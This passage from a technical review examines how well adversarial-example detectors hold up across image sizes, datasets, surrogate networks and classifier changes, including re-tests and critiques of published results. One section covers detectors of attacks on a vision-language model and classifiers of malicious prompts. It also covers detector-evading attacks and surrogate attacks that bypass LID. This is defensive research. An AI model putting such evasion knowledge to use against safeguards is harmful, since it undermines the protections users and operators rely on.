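| CelebA-HQ | 64×64 | 84.3 | 48.1 | 50.3 |
| CelebA-HQ | 128×128 | 93.6 | 55.2 | 51.6 |
| ImageNet | 32×32 | 71.7 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| ImageNet | 64×64 | 78.5 | 49.3 | 60.8 |
| ImageNet | 128×128 | 77.3 | 66.7 | 60.0 |

On faces, AutoAttack was much easier to detect on larger images. As image size increased, the detection rate rose from 68% to 86% to 97%, while the false positive rate, calculated from F1 and the detection rate, fell from 28% to 18% to 10%. Detection of DeepFool and C&W stayed close to chance.

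On ImageNet, the detector does no better than guessing against DeepFool and C&W, even though its scores look better. At 128 pixels, it flagged every DeepFool image and every clean one, which gives an F1 of 66.7% on a balanced test set. For C&W at the same size, it flagged 75% of attacked images and 75% of clean ones.

A budget of 8/255 applies separately to each color value of each pixel, so a fixed-budget attack makes a larger total change to a larger image. If every value changes by the full budget, the L2 distance is 1.74 for an image 32 pixels a side, 3.48 at 64 and 6.96 at 128. Nothing in the design of DeepFool or C&W requires a larger change to a larger image.

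The effect was weaker on ImageNet. From 64 to 128 pixels, detection of AutoAttack rose only from 79% to 81%, while false positives rose from 22% to 29%. The attack success rate under detection does not count false alarms, so its fall from 21% to 19% looks like an improvement. The test sets appear to contain 300 attacked images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Other fixed-budget attacks became easier to detect on ImageNet, with F1 for BIM rising from 71% at 32 pixels to 81% at 128. Faces are smoother than most ImageNet photographs, so added high-frequency noise may stand out more in them.

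The version of the detector that reads the classifier's feature maps already had an F1 of 99.7% for AutoAttack on ImageNet at 32 pixels, so larger images could hardly help it. For a detector that reads only pixels, a CIFAR-10 score may underestimate how well it detects fixed-budget attacks on large photographs. There is no sign that larger images also help with minimal-perturbation attacks.

### Trained detectors moved to new images

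In the experiments above, the researchers retrained each detector for the new dataset. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) applies a trained detector to other datasets without retraining it. The detector breaks an image into patterns that differ in position and frequency, and a support vector machine classifies the result. The attack is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network when added to most images. The test uses ImageNet and three face datasets (MEDS, Multi-PIE and PubFig). The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

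| Trained on | Tested on | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MEDS | 98.6% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet | Multi-PIE | 99.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| MEDS | ImageNet | 95.0% | 35% | 79.9% |
| PubFig | ImageNet | 98.9% | 45% | 77.2% |
| Multi-PIE | ImageNet | 99.9% | 82% | 58.8% |

The detector trained on Multi-PIE caught nearly every attack on ImageNet but also flagged 82% of the clean photographs. It had learned what clean images look like from faces alone, and probably classified the fine texture of fur, grass or gravel as an attack. The detector trained on ImageNet worked on faces because ImageNet contains a much wider variety of images. Accuracy was at least 95% when a detector trained on one face collection was tested on another.

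The paper doesn't report AUCs for these tests, so it's unclear whether a new threshold would have prevented the false alarms. The attack probably made transfer easier, since using one fixed pattern for every image leaves a more regular trace than computing changes separately for each image.

Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, report successful transfer between datasets after setting a new threshold. Their detector is a small three-layer network trained separately from the classifier. They define the energy of a layer as the average absolute value of its outputs. Training pushes the energy of clean images towards 0.1 in every layer and that of PGD images towards 0.9, 1.3 and 2.3 in the three layers. To move the detector to another dataset, they keep its weights, run 200 clean images from that dataset through it and set the threshold at the energy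 that 5% of those images exceed.

A detector trained on Tiny-ImageNet did about as well on CIFAR-100 as detectors trained on CIFAR-100. The detectors trained on CIFAR-100 had AUCs of about 98% for FGSM and PGD, and 75% to 79% for C&W, AutoAttack and Square. A detector trained on CIFAR-100 scored 50% on FAB, a minimal-perturbation attack.

These figures are probably not true AUCs, because they change with the threshold and an AUC doesn't. The highest is 98%, which matches the rounded average of a 100% detection rate and a 95% acceptance rate for clean images. If the other figures are averages of the same kind, a score of 79% means that the detector caught 63% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. The paper's error rates support this reading. In one test, C&W examples fooled the unprotected classifier every time, and 39% still got through when Moitra and colleagues added the detector.

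The datasets in this experiment are also fairly similar. Tiny-ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 all consist of small colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, so they differ from each other much less than face images differ from ImageNet. Setting a new threshold on clean images from the new dataset also prevents the kind of false alarms that the face detectors produced. A detector's owner can usually do this, because clean images are easy to collect.

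Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022), in *DAD*, go further and adjust the detector's weights to the new dataset. They train a detector on the logits of a classifier for one dataset, then adapt it using clean and attacked images from another dataset, without telling it which are which. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they report catching 91.42% of adversarial examples. The adaptation minimises

$$L = L_{\text{ent}} - \delta L_{\text{div}} + \lambda L_{\text{pseudo}}$$

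The first term favours confident answers. The second favours an even split between "clean" and "adversarial" across the whole collection. The third pulls each image towards the label of the group it most resembles.

An even split is correct when half of the images are attacked, as in this kind of test. If attacks were rare, the same term would push the detector to flag many clean images. The adaptation also requires images altered by the new attack, which can be unlabelled but may not be available when the detector is in use.

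### Vision-language models and language models

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) provides stronger evidence that a detector can carry over to very different images. Its detector, SAEgis, uses a sparse autoencoder inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and answers in text. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features, here 64 out of 32,768.

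To find the features that respond to attacks, SAEgis compares 100 attacked images with 800 clean ones and keeps the 256 features whose activity differs most. It then counts how many of these features are active in a new image. It flags the image if the count is higher than for 98 of 100 other clean images, so it should wrongly flag about 2% of clean images.

The experiments use two collections of ordinary photographs, NIPS17 and LLaVA, and a collection of medical images. The three attacks, SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, all mislead the model about what an image shows. In the tests across datasets, the attack stays the same, and both the features and the threshold come from the original dataset. This is harder than the test by Moitra and colleagues, who set the threshold on the new dataset.

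The table compares SAEgis with two other detectors. One averages the activations of clean images and attacked images separately, then assigns a new image to the closer average. The other, PIP, prompts the model with an irrelevant question about the image and classifies the resulting attention pattern. SAEgis and the averaging detector combine three layers here. The figures are percentages averaged over all the tests.

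| Detector | Same dataset: precision | Same dataset: detection rate | New dataset: precision | New dataset: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations | 97.6 | 98.6 | 71.4 | 99.9 |
| PIP | 97.8 | 92.4 | 96.8 | 70.4 |
| SAEgis | 97.7 | 97.0 | 93.1 | 96.2 |

The averaging detector, PIP and SAEgis all did well on their original dataset. On new datasets, the averaging detector raised many false alarms and PIP missed many attacks, while SAEgis did almost as well as before. When the M-Attack test moved from medical images to LLaVA photographs, the averaging detector flagged about 95% of the clean images. Its "clean" average came from medical images, so ordinary photographs were probably far from it whether or not anyone had attacked them.

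SAEgis had a milder form of the same problem. When it moved from medical images to NIPS17, it caught every FOA-Attack image but wrongly flagged 22 of 100 clean ones, instead of the intended two. Resetting the threshold using clean NIPS17 images might correct this.

The researchers chose the layers and the number of features using one of the test conditions, in which the attack was FOA-Attack and the dataset changed from NIPS17 to medical images. This probably had little effect on the averages, because the F1 score in that test was 95.3%, close to the 94.4% average across all twelve cross-dataset tests.

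Other tests changed the attack but kept the dataset. SAEgis did as well on M-Attack and FOA-Attack with features chosen on SSA-CWA as with features chosen on those attacks. The averaging detector's performance didn't drop either, so the sparse features had no advantage here. Both detectors needed several layers. SAEgis caught 35% of M-Attack images on NIPS17 when it used only a layer near the language part of the model, compared with 91% when it used the first vision layer. M-Attack and FOA-Attack activate almost the same features, so testing on both is little more than one test of transfer between attacks. No test changed the dataset and the attack together.

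Classifiers of malicious prompts also do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained such classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 99.6% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 91.2% when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Across four language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. On the six datasets with official test sets, holding out the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can often give the right answer by recognising the dataset.

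## Experiments that change the network the attack was prepared on

In most of the tests so far, the attacker used the target classifier's own gradients. Images prepared on a separate surrogate network often fool the target too, but they may produce different activations in its hidden layers than images from a direct attack. LID, kernel density and Mahalanobis distance all depend on those activations.

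### Same outputs, different activations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a simple model to show how two networks can agree on every output and still differ inside. Suppose one network turns an image $x$ into hidden activations $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and output weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. Its output is

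$$(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The two networks give identical outputs for every image, so an altered image that fools one also fools the other. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the hidden activations changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the most damaging vector of its length for the first network, the second network's output changes on average by only about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as much, where $H$ is the number of activations, or 3.5% as much when $H = 512$.

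Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Pixel changes prepared on one network worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Changes to the hidden activations mostly failed on other networks, though those at the first layer sometimes worked.

This explains only part of the problem for detectors. If two networks had exactly the same outputs, they would have the same gradients with respect to the pixels. A surrogate attack would then produce the same images as a direct attack, and the target's hidden layers would respond identically. But real networks agree only roughly. A direct attack such as PGD keeps raising the target's loss after the label has changed. A surrogate attack follows the surrogate's loss, so it may cross the target's decision boundary in another direction and end up much closer to that boundary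 than a direct attack would.

Suppose the target network has two hidden activations, both 0 for a clean image, and the label changes when their sum exceeds 2. A direct attack, prepared on the target itself, moves them to 5 and 1. A surrogate attack, prepared on another network, moves them to 1 and 1.5. Both sums exceed 2, so both attacks change the label. A detector trained on direct attacks to flag any image whose first activation exceeds 3 will catch only the direct attack.

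### A surrogate with one extra dropout layer

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested detectors on adversarial CIFAR-10 images prepared on a surrogate whose architecture differed from the target's by one added dropout layer. A dropout layer has no weights, so when dropout is off the two networks differ only in their trained weights. The table gives detection rates for PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | What it reads | Direct attack | Surrogate attack |
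|---|---|---|---|
| LID | hidden activations | 94.4% | 2.8% |
| Kernel density with dropout uncertainty | last hidden layer and outputs | 92.3% | 1.9% |
| Pixel statistics | pixels | 57% | 51% |
| Feature squeezing | outputs before and after squeezing | 8% | 46% |

The two detectors that read hidden activations almost stopped working in the surrogate test. If LID's false positive rate was 5%, for example, the worked model of detection scores would put the attacked images 3.2 standard deviations above the clean average in the direct test and 0.3 below it in the surrogate test. The pixel-statistics detector wasn't very good in either test, but its performance barely changed, probably because PGD can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 whichever network supplies the gradients.

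Feature squeezing improved, which fits the idea that surrogate attacks end up closer to the target's boundary. A direct PGD attack pushes an image so far into the wrong class that blurring it or reducing its colour depth doesn't change the prediction much. The same treatment can change the prediction of an image nearer the boundary enough for the detector to flag it.

The same idea may explain why dropout uncertainty failed. A detector trained on images far past the boundary would learn to treat low uncertainty as a sign of attack, as in Ma and colleagues' matched test on BIM-b, so it would miss images near the boundary.

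A less interesting explanation is that many of the surrogate attacks failed. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only adversarial examples that fool the classifier, but that definition doesn't specify whether the surrogate or the target had to be fooled here. Their benchmark page, *detectors review*, shows that direct PGD reduced the target's accuracy from 89.11% to 0.78%, but it has no corresponding figure for the surrogate attacks. If they counted success on the surrogate, the target may still have classified some of the images correctly. LID would have been unlikely to flag those images, because its training treats harmless noisy copies as clean.

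The feature squeezing result suggests that failed attacks aren't the whole explanation. Mild blurring seldom changes a confident, correct prediction, so the target network was probably wrong or unsure on most of the 46% of images that feature squeezing flagged. The other 54% could be misclassified with high confidence or still classified correctly.

The drop also depends on the detectors' training data. LID and the combined density and uncertainty detector are usually trained on direct attacks on the target. If that was the case here, the experiment measured how well they transfer to attacks prepared on a surrogate, and retraining them on surrogate attacks might recover some of the loss.

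### Counting only the attacks that worked

*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* tests LID against attacks prepared on surrogate networks, and reports enough detail to separate successful attacks from failed ones. The targets were the networks that Ma and colleagues had released, and the surrogates were Carlini and Wagner's networks. Lu and colleagues trained each detector on direct attacks on the target, using the same attack and confidence as in the test.

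They report the share of attacked images that LID flagged, the share that the target classified correctly, and the share that the target classified correctly and LID did not flag. From these one can calculate the detection rate among images that fooled the target. The table shows the results for C&W.

| Dataset | Confidence ($\kappa$) | Target still correct | Flagged, all images | Flagged, images that fooled the target | Flagged, direct attack |
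|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 98.9% | 25.9% | 45% | 58.6% |
| MNIST | 10 | 90.4% | 39.4% | 41% | 53.8% |
| MNIST | 20 | 58.0% | 34.7% | 32% | 36.8% |
| MNIST | 30 | 23.4% | 38.1% | 34% | 31.5% |
| MNIST | 40 | 5.2% | 36.3% | 35% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 96.3% | 1.0% | 0% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.5% | 9.7% | 44% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 91.0% | 16.1% | 51% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 88.2% | 17.5% | 44% | 43.3% |
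| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 84.5% | 17.7% | 39% | 40.4% |

At confidence 0 on CIFAR-10, LID flagged 1% of the images, compared with 89% in the direct test. But the target still classified 96% of the images correctly, so most of the attacks had failed, and the drop is not directly comparable to the one that Aldahdooh and colleagues found. The published percentages fit a test of 785 images, of which the target misclassified 29. LID missed all 29. The target was probably already close to misclassifying these images, so even a tiny change prepared on another network could be enough.

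At confidence 20 and above on CIFAR-10, LID caught 39% to 51% of the successful surrogate attacks and 40% to 43% of the direct ones. Changing the network made little difference because LID already missed more than half of the direct attacks. However, the successful surrogate attacks are a selected group and may involve easier images than the direct test.

MNIST at confidence 40 is the fairest test, because nearly all of the attacks worked. Detection fell from 49% to 35%. At confidence 30 it rose from 31% to 34%, although the target still classified 23% of those images correctly. For the version of EAD that measures distance by a combination of L1 and L2, detection at confidence 40 fell from 46% to 31%.

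Lu and colleagues correctly conclude that LID has limited ability to characterise transferred adversarial examples, but on CIFAR-10 most of the weakness at high confidence already appeared in the direct test. They again give no false positive rates. On MNIST at confidence 30, LID flagged 53% of the attacked images that the target classified correctly and 34% of those that fooled the target.

*An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) found little or no drop in AUC compared with direct attacks when the attack was prepared on a surrogate network. It tested LID, Mahalanobis distance and a new detector, PD, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing. The surrogate and the target were both LeNets, small convolutional networks of the same design.

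That experiment counted an attack as successful if it fooled the surrogate, so some of the images may not have fooled the target. If so, the detectors were partly responding to the changes to the images rather than to the target's errors. The detectors also ran unsupervised, so they could not learn from attacked examples what a direct attack on the target looks like. Either fact could explain why they did so much better than LID did in the CIFAR-10 tests. The larger changes that attacks usually make to MNIST digits could also explain it.

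### Moving a detector to a new classifier

The network's owner may also replace it. A detector that reads hidden activations then receives different values, and often a different number of them. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tries to keep most of the old detector and train only the part that connects it to the new classifier.

The original detector takes activations from four stages of the old classifier and turns each stage into a list of 128 numbers. A graph neural network links the four lists according to their similarity, mixes information between them, and produces a score. After the classifier changes, the graph network stays fixed. New layers learn to turn the new classifier's activations into lists $v^t_i$, and a small network $R_i$ corrects each list using the corresponding list $v^s_i$ from the old classifier, which processes the same image:

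$$\tilde v^t_i = v^t_i + 0.1\tanh\left(R_i(v^t_i, v^s_i)\right)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can't change any number by more than 0.1.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three changes of classifier on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN. They used four attacks and gave the new detector between 1% and 100% of the available training data. The table shows AUCs averaged over datasets, attacks and amounts of data.

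| Old classifier | New classifier | Old detector reused | New detector from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ResNet34 | 44.4% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| ResNet34 | ResNet18 | 31.1% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | 14.1% | 78.1% | 85.0% |
| Average | | 29.9% | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The reused detector did worse than guessing, but this was an especially hard test because all four attacks were designed to lower the detector's score as well as fool the classifier. That can make attacked images score lower than clean ones. The MobileNetV2 case also barely tests reuse, because its activations don't match the old detector's input layers in number and random, untrained layers had to connect them.

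With 1% of the data, training a detector from scratch gave a higher average AUC (78.9%) than GraphRectify (76.4%). GraphRectify did better with 5% or more. Its largest advantage was on SVHN, where it reached 95.4% with all the data, while the detector trained from scratch reached 82.1%.

The comparison may favour GraphRectify. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the detector trained from scratch had at most 100 training steps in five passes, while GraphRectify started with a graph network that had already been trained. More data didn't reliably help the detector trained from scratch. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 91.6% with 10% of the data and 88.8% with all of it. Longer training might narrow the gap, though on SVHN both methods had 30 passes and the gap was still large.

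The attack may also have been weaker against GraphRectify. The method blocks gradients through the old classifier during training. If the attack used the same blocked path, it couldn't account for how a change to the image would alter the old classifier's activations. GraphRectify also has to run both classifiers on every image, so the owner can't retire the old one.

### Testing images in groups

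*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids training on attacked images. Its method compares a group of incoming images with a group of known clean ones and tests whether both could come from the same source. It therefore doesn't need to learn how the target's activations respond to a direct attack, although it still uses those activations.

USAD combines two measurements. Variance discrepancy compares how widely the two groups spread in the classifier's last hidden layer. With a similarity measure $\ell$ that equals 1 for identical activations, the spread of a group is

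$$V = 1 - \text{average } \ell \text{ over all pairs of different images}$$

and the variance discrepancy is $(V_{\text{clean}} - V_{\text{new}})^2$. If the average similarity is 0.6 among the clean images and 0.3 among the new ones, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7 and the discrepancy is 0.09. Squaring means that an unusually small spread counts as much as an unusually large one. The second measurement adds random noise to each image many times and compares how the activations vary in response.

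USAD sets its threshold with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the clean and new images together, splits them into two random groups and recalculates the combined statistic. USAD raises an alarm if the statistic for the original groups exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, which limits false alarms to about 5% of clean groups.

The table shows how often three methods flagged groups of 50 CIFAR-10 images containing different numbers of PGD examples with a perturbation budget of 4/255. SAMMD is an earlier group test that mainly compares averages.

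| Attacked images in the group | SAMMD | Variance discrepancy alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 34.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 19.6% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 77.8% | 35.0% |
| 0 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

On groups of ten images, all of them attacked, USAD raised an alarm every time, while SAMMD did so 29.2% of the time. Variance discrepancy alone did better than USAD on mixed groups, but it was much easier to evade. Against an attack designed to minimise the detector's own statistic, its detection rate with ten attacked images fell from 100% to 18.6%, while USAD's fell to 81.8%. With twenty images, USAD detected the attack 99.8% of the time.

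These results come from direct attacks. Zhou and colleagues also prepared attacks on WideResNets and a Swin Transformer and tried to detect them from the activations of a ResNet-18. They report that USAD outperforms earlier group tests on these transferred attacks too.

USAD's detection rates aren't comparable with those of a detector that tests images one at a time, because a USAD alarm applies to a whole group and doesn't identify the attacked images. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, only about 0.5% of groups of 50 contain an attack, and almost all of those contain just one, which is too few for USAD to detect reliably. The method is better suited to detecting an attacker who sends many altered images in a short time.

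A million clean images make 20,000 groups of 50, so a 5% false alarm rate would produce 1,000 false alarms. A harmless change in the incoming images can cause more, because the test checks for any difference from the clean reference group that affects its two measurements.

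## Independent re-tests under one protocol

Two papers that report conflicting results for a detector usually differ in their images, networks, attack settings and thresholds. Independent researchers can remove most of these differences by running several detectors on the same attacked images. Aldahdooh and colleagues did this for eight detectors on four datasets, using a single code base that they released.

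### Eight detectors on the same attacks

Each dataset had its own classifier. Three small convolutional networks reached accuracies of 98.7% on MNIST, 95.0% on SVHN and 89.1% on CIFAR-10, and the larger DenseNet201 reached 65% on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W, DeepFool and JSMA attacks targeted each classifier directly, using its gradients, with 17 to 19 combinations of attack and setting per dataset. The attacker did not know about the detector.

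Four of the detectors are familiar: LID, kernel density combined with dropout uncertainty, feature squeezing and MagNet. The other four work as follows.

- NSS (natural scene statistics) checks whether neighbouring pixel values are related in the way they are in ordinary photographs.
- DNR (deep neural rejection) trains classifiers on three of the network's layers and rejects an image if their combined confidence is low.
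- SFAD, which Aldahdooh and colleagues designed themselves, adds estimates of uncertainty to a similar design. It also checks whether the detector and the original classifier agree on the label.
- NIC (neural-network invariant checking) learns which activations are normal at each layer and how consecutive layers normally relate to each other.

LID and the density-and-uncertainty detector were trained separately for each attack on 70% of the test data and tested on the other 30%. NSS was trained only on PGD images, and the other five detectors only on clean images. The table therefore mixes matched tests, detector transfer and unsupervised detection. Each cell gives the average detection rate followed by the average false positive rate, both in per cent.

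| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | 53.0 / 2.3 | 46.3 / 3.9 | 48.7 / 8.6 | 30.6 / 1.9 |
| LID | 76.1 / 1.2 | 67.1 / 10.0 | 58.5 / 10.8 | 45.9 / 8.1 |
| NSS | 77.2 / 0.0 | 47.9 / 6.6 | 54.2 / 0.5 | 44.8 / 21.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 94.6 / 5.3 | 43.9 / 5.1 | 35.1 / 5.1 | 28.6 / 5.3 |
| MagNet | 78.7 / 0.2 | 10.1 / 0.8 | 40.4 / 0.5 | 1.2 / 0.9 |
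| DNR | 67.2 / 10.0 | 27.2 / 10.0 | 34.5 / 10.0 | not run |
| SFAD | 90.0 / 10.8 | 51.7 / 10.9 | 49.8 / 11.0 | 35.5 / 16.4 |
| NIC | 99.8 / 10.1 | 78.7 / 10.1 | 85.7 / 10.0 | 100.0 / 10.1 |

Every detector except NIC did worse on each of the other datasets than on MNIST. Feature squeezing did worse partly because of its settings. On MNIST it reduced each pixel to pure black or white, so a black pixel that an attack had brightened by 80/255 became black again. That would ruin a colour photograph, so on the other datasets it kept 32 levels per colour value. Those levels are about 8/255 apart, so a change of 8/255 usually survives as a change of one level.

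Detection rates alone aren't enough to rank the detectors, because their false positive rates range from 0% to 22%. On Tiny-ImageNet, LID and NSS both caught about 45% of attacks on average, but NSS wrongly flagged almost three times as many clean images. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these rates correspond to AUCs of about 82% for LID and 68% for NSS.

An average over attacks also depends on which attacks are included, and 13 of the 18 settings on CIFAR-10 use FGSM, BIM or PGD. In those 18 settings, feature squeezing caught 78% of JSMA images but only 0.2% of PGD images with a budget of 16/255. MagNet's average of 10.1% is a poor guide to its detection rate on any one attack. It caught every FGSM image with a budget of 32/255 and 57% of DeepFool images, but in 14 of the 18 settings it flagged attacked images less often than clean ones.

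Aldahdooh and colleagues also ran four attacks that need no gradients, and the detectors ranked differently against these. On CIFAR-10, SFAD's average rose from 51.7% to 93.0% and LID's from 67.1% to 88.8%, while NIC's fell from 78.7% to 58.2%. The team designed SFAD themselves, but the main table gives little sign that they favoured it. SFAD comes third there on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the accompanying text calls it the best in general on MNIST.

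Some of the lowest detection rates may come from the threshold. In five of the 17 settings on Tiny-ImageNet, LID flagged no images, attacked or clean. Without those five zeros, its average detection rate on Tiny-ImageNet would be 65% instead of 46%. On MNIST, the density-and-uncertainty detector caught 74% of PGD images with an L2 budget of 1 but 0.04% with a budget of 1.5. Both detectors use logistic regression, which normally flags an image when it puts the probability of an attack above 50%. Because they train on a clean and a noisy image for every attacked one, they flag an image only if its features are at least twice as common among attacked images as among the rest. If no image meets that condition, the detector flags nothing, even though attacked images may still tend to score higher. AUCs would show how well the detectors still ranked attacked images above the rest in those cases,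 but the re-test used detection and false positive rates.

### Where the gaps come from

These detection rates can't be compared directly with the AUCs in the original papers, because the two are different metrics. For density and uncertainty on MNIST, for example, Feinman and colleagues reported an AUC of 92.6%, while the re-test found a detection rate of 53%. The table below converts the original AUCs into detection rates at the re-test's false positive rates, again assuming normal scores with equal spread. The AUCs for LID come from Ma and colleagues' matched tests.

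| Test | Original AUC | Implied detection rate | Re-tested detection rate | Re-tested false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty, MNIST, all attacks | 92.6% | 52% | 53.0% | 2.3% |
| Density and uncertainty, CIFAR-10, all attacks | 85.5% | 40% | 46.3% | 3.9% |
| Density and uncertainty, SVHN, all attacks | 90.2% | 68% | 48.7% | 8.6% |
| LID, CIFAR-10, FGSM (8/255) | 82.4% | 32% | 53.0% | 3.8% |
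| LID, CIFAR-10, JSMA | 95.9% | 75% | 82.3% | 3.7% |
| LID, CIFAR-10, BIM (8/255) | 99.8% | 99% | 88.1% | 3.7% |
| LID, CIFAR-10, C&W | 98.9% | 99% | 64.5% | 20.6% |

For density and uncertainty, the change of metric can explain the whole gap on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it leaves about 19 points unexplained on SVHN. The two papers use different attacks and networks, so the close agreement on MNIST is partly luck. Still, there is no sign of a collapse in detection performance.

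LID did better on FGSM and JSMA in the re-test than its original AUCs imply, somewhat worse on BIM, and much worse on C&W. Neither the different metric nor a stricter threshold can explain the gap on C&W, since the detector flagged a fifth of clean images and still missed a third of the attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues used the L-infinity form of C&W and a different network. They also used 30 neighbours on CIFAR-10 and 20 on SVHN, while Ma and colleagues had used 20 and 30 respectively, but LID's AUC changed little with that number. Lee and colleagues had already measured an AUC of only 82.2% for LID on C&W with a ResNet. At the re-test's false positive rate, that AUC implies a detection rate of 69%, close to the 64.5% in the re-test. LID's original C&W result therefore probably depends on details of the network or the attack that neither Lee's group nor Aldahdooh's reproduced.

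MagNet's gap has a different cause. Its detection rate on CIFAR-10 is at least 80% in the review's summary of published results, but 10.1% in the re-test. MagNet first rejects images that its reconstruction networks (autoencoders) reproduce badly. It then passes the rest through an autoencoder, which may remove the attack, and classifies the result. The original paper counts an attack as stopped if either stage works, while Aldahdooh and colleagues tested only the first and warn readers that their results differ for this reason. For example, if the first stage rejected 10% of attacks and the second stopped 80% of the rest, the whole defence would stop 82%.

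Even the first stage was incomplete. MagNet can also compare the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction, but the re-test's settings list only the reconstruction error. The thresholds were also stricter than planned. On the colour datasets, the target false positive rate was 5%, but the measured rate was below 1%. A looser threshold would probably have helped little on CIFAR-10, where most attacks triggered no more alarms than clean images did.

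Aldahdooh and colleagues found that feature squeezing had strong results on MNIST and medium to poor results on other datasets. They describe this as consistent with the original paper, although they don't print the two sets of figures side by side.

### A detector that catches everything

On Tiny-ImageNet, NIC caught 100% of adversarial images in all 17 gradient-based settings and in all four attacks that need no gradients. These attacks have little in common. One rotates and shifts the image, another changes a handful of pixels, and a PGD attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 would change each colour value by only about 1/255 if it spread the change evenly. On CIFAR-10, where images are simpler, NIC caught 44% of FGSM images with a budget of 8/255 and 52% of JSMA images.

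The result may be genuine, since DenseNet201 is far deeper than the other three classifiers and gives NIC many more layers to check. The review also cites good results on ImageNet from NIC's original paper, with a false positive rate of 14.6% on one network. But, as with *FeatureLens*, the attacked images may have gone through a processing step that the clean ones skipped. Attack programs clip pixel values, convert between number formats, and save and reload files. A detector that checks every layer might detect traces of any of these steps.

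Another possibility to rule out is that NIC's false positive rates were measured on the same clean images used to fit its last stage. That stage is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around clean data. The user sets roughly what share of the training images may fall outside the boundary, in this case 10%. The measured false positive rates on the four datasets all lie between 9.99% and 10.12%, which would be expected if the training images had been reused. A model that fits its training images too closely could then flag almost every new image, attacked or not, while its measured false positive rate stayed near 10%.

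Three inexpensive controls would separate these explanations:

- Send clean images through each attack program with the budget set to zero. NIC should flag about 10% of them. If it flags nearly all of them, it is detecting the processing.
- Measure the false positive rate on clean images that played no part in training NIC or setting its thresholds.
- Raise the budget in small steps from zero. Real detection should start near 10% and climb, whereas a processing trace would push it to 100% at once.

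The black border that Carlini and Wagner found behind another detector's perfect scores on MNIST shows why such a result deserves this effort.

### When the re-test is wrong

Independent testers also make mistakes, and a survey can spread them further than a single paper would. In 2019 Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC, a platform with its own versions of many attacks and defences, and used it to compare them. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) examined four of the attacks and one of the defences and found at least one significant flaw in each. None of the five was a detector, but the same mistakes could occur in a test of detectors.

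The attacks were too weak. The table compares the success rates in DEEPSEC with those from other implementations.

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Other result | Source of the other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version, run on DEEPSEC's model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | the official version in the CleverHans library |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | earlier published work |

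The defence was PGD adversarial training, which trains a classifier to label PGD images correctly. DEEPSEC's version mixed in clean images, used a small network where the method needs a large one, and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. DEEPSEC concluded that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better than PGD training, which contradicted earlier results.

Carlini also criticises DEEPSEC for testing defences only on images that had fooled the undefended classifier, because the denominator then varied between attacks. Against PGD adversarial training, an attack called LLC fooled about 52 of 134 images (39%), while a stronger one, ILLC, fooled 163 of 1,000 (16.3%). The weaker attack therefore looks more successful, although it fooled fewer images. Aldahdooh and colleagues also leave out failed attempts, which is sensible for a detection rate, but their averages give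 a weak attack the same weight as one that nearly always works.

Results also vary by chance. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so two runs could easily differ by 10 points even if nothing else changed. DEEPSEC gave no error bars, and the detection tables in the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues give only one figure for each attack.

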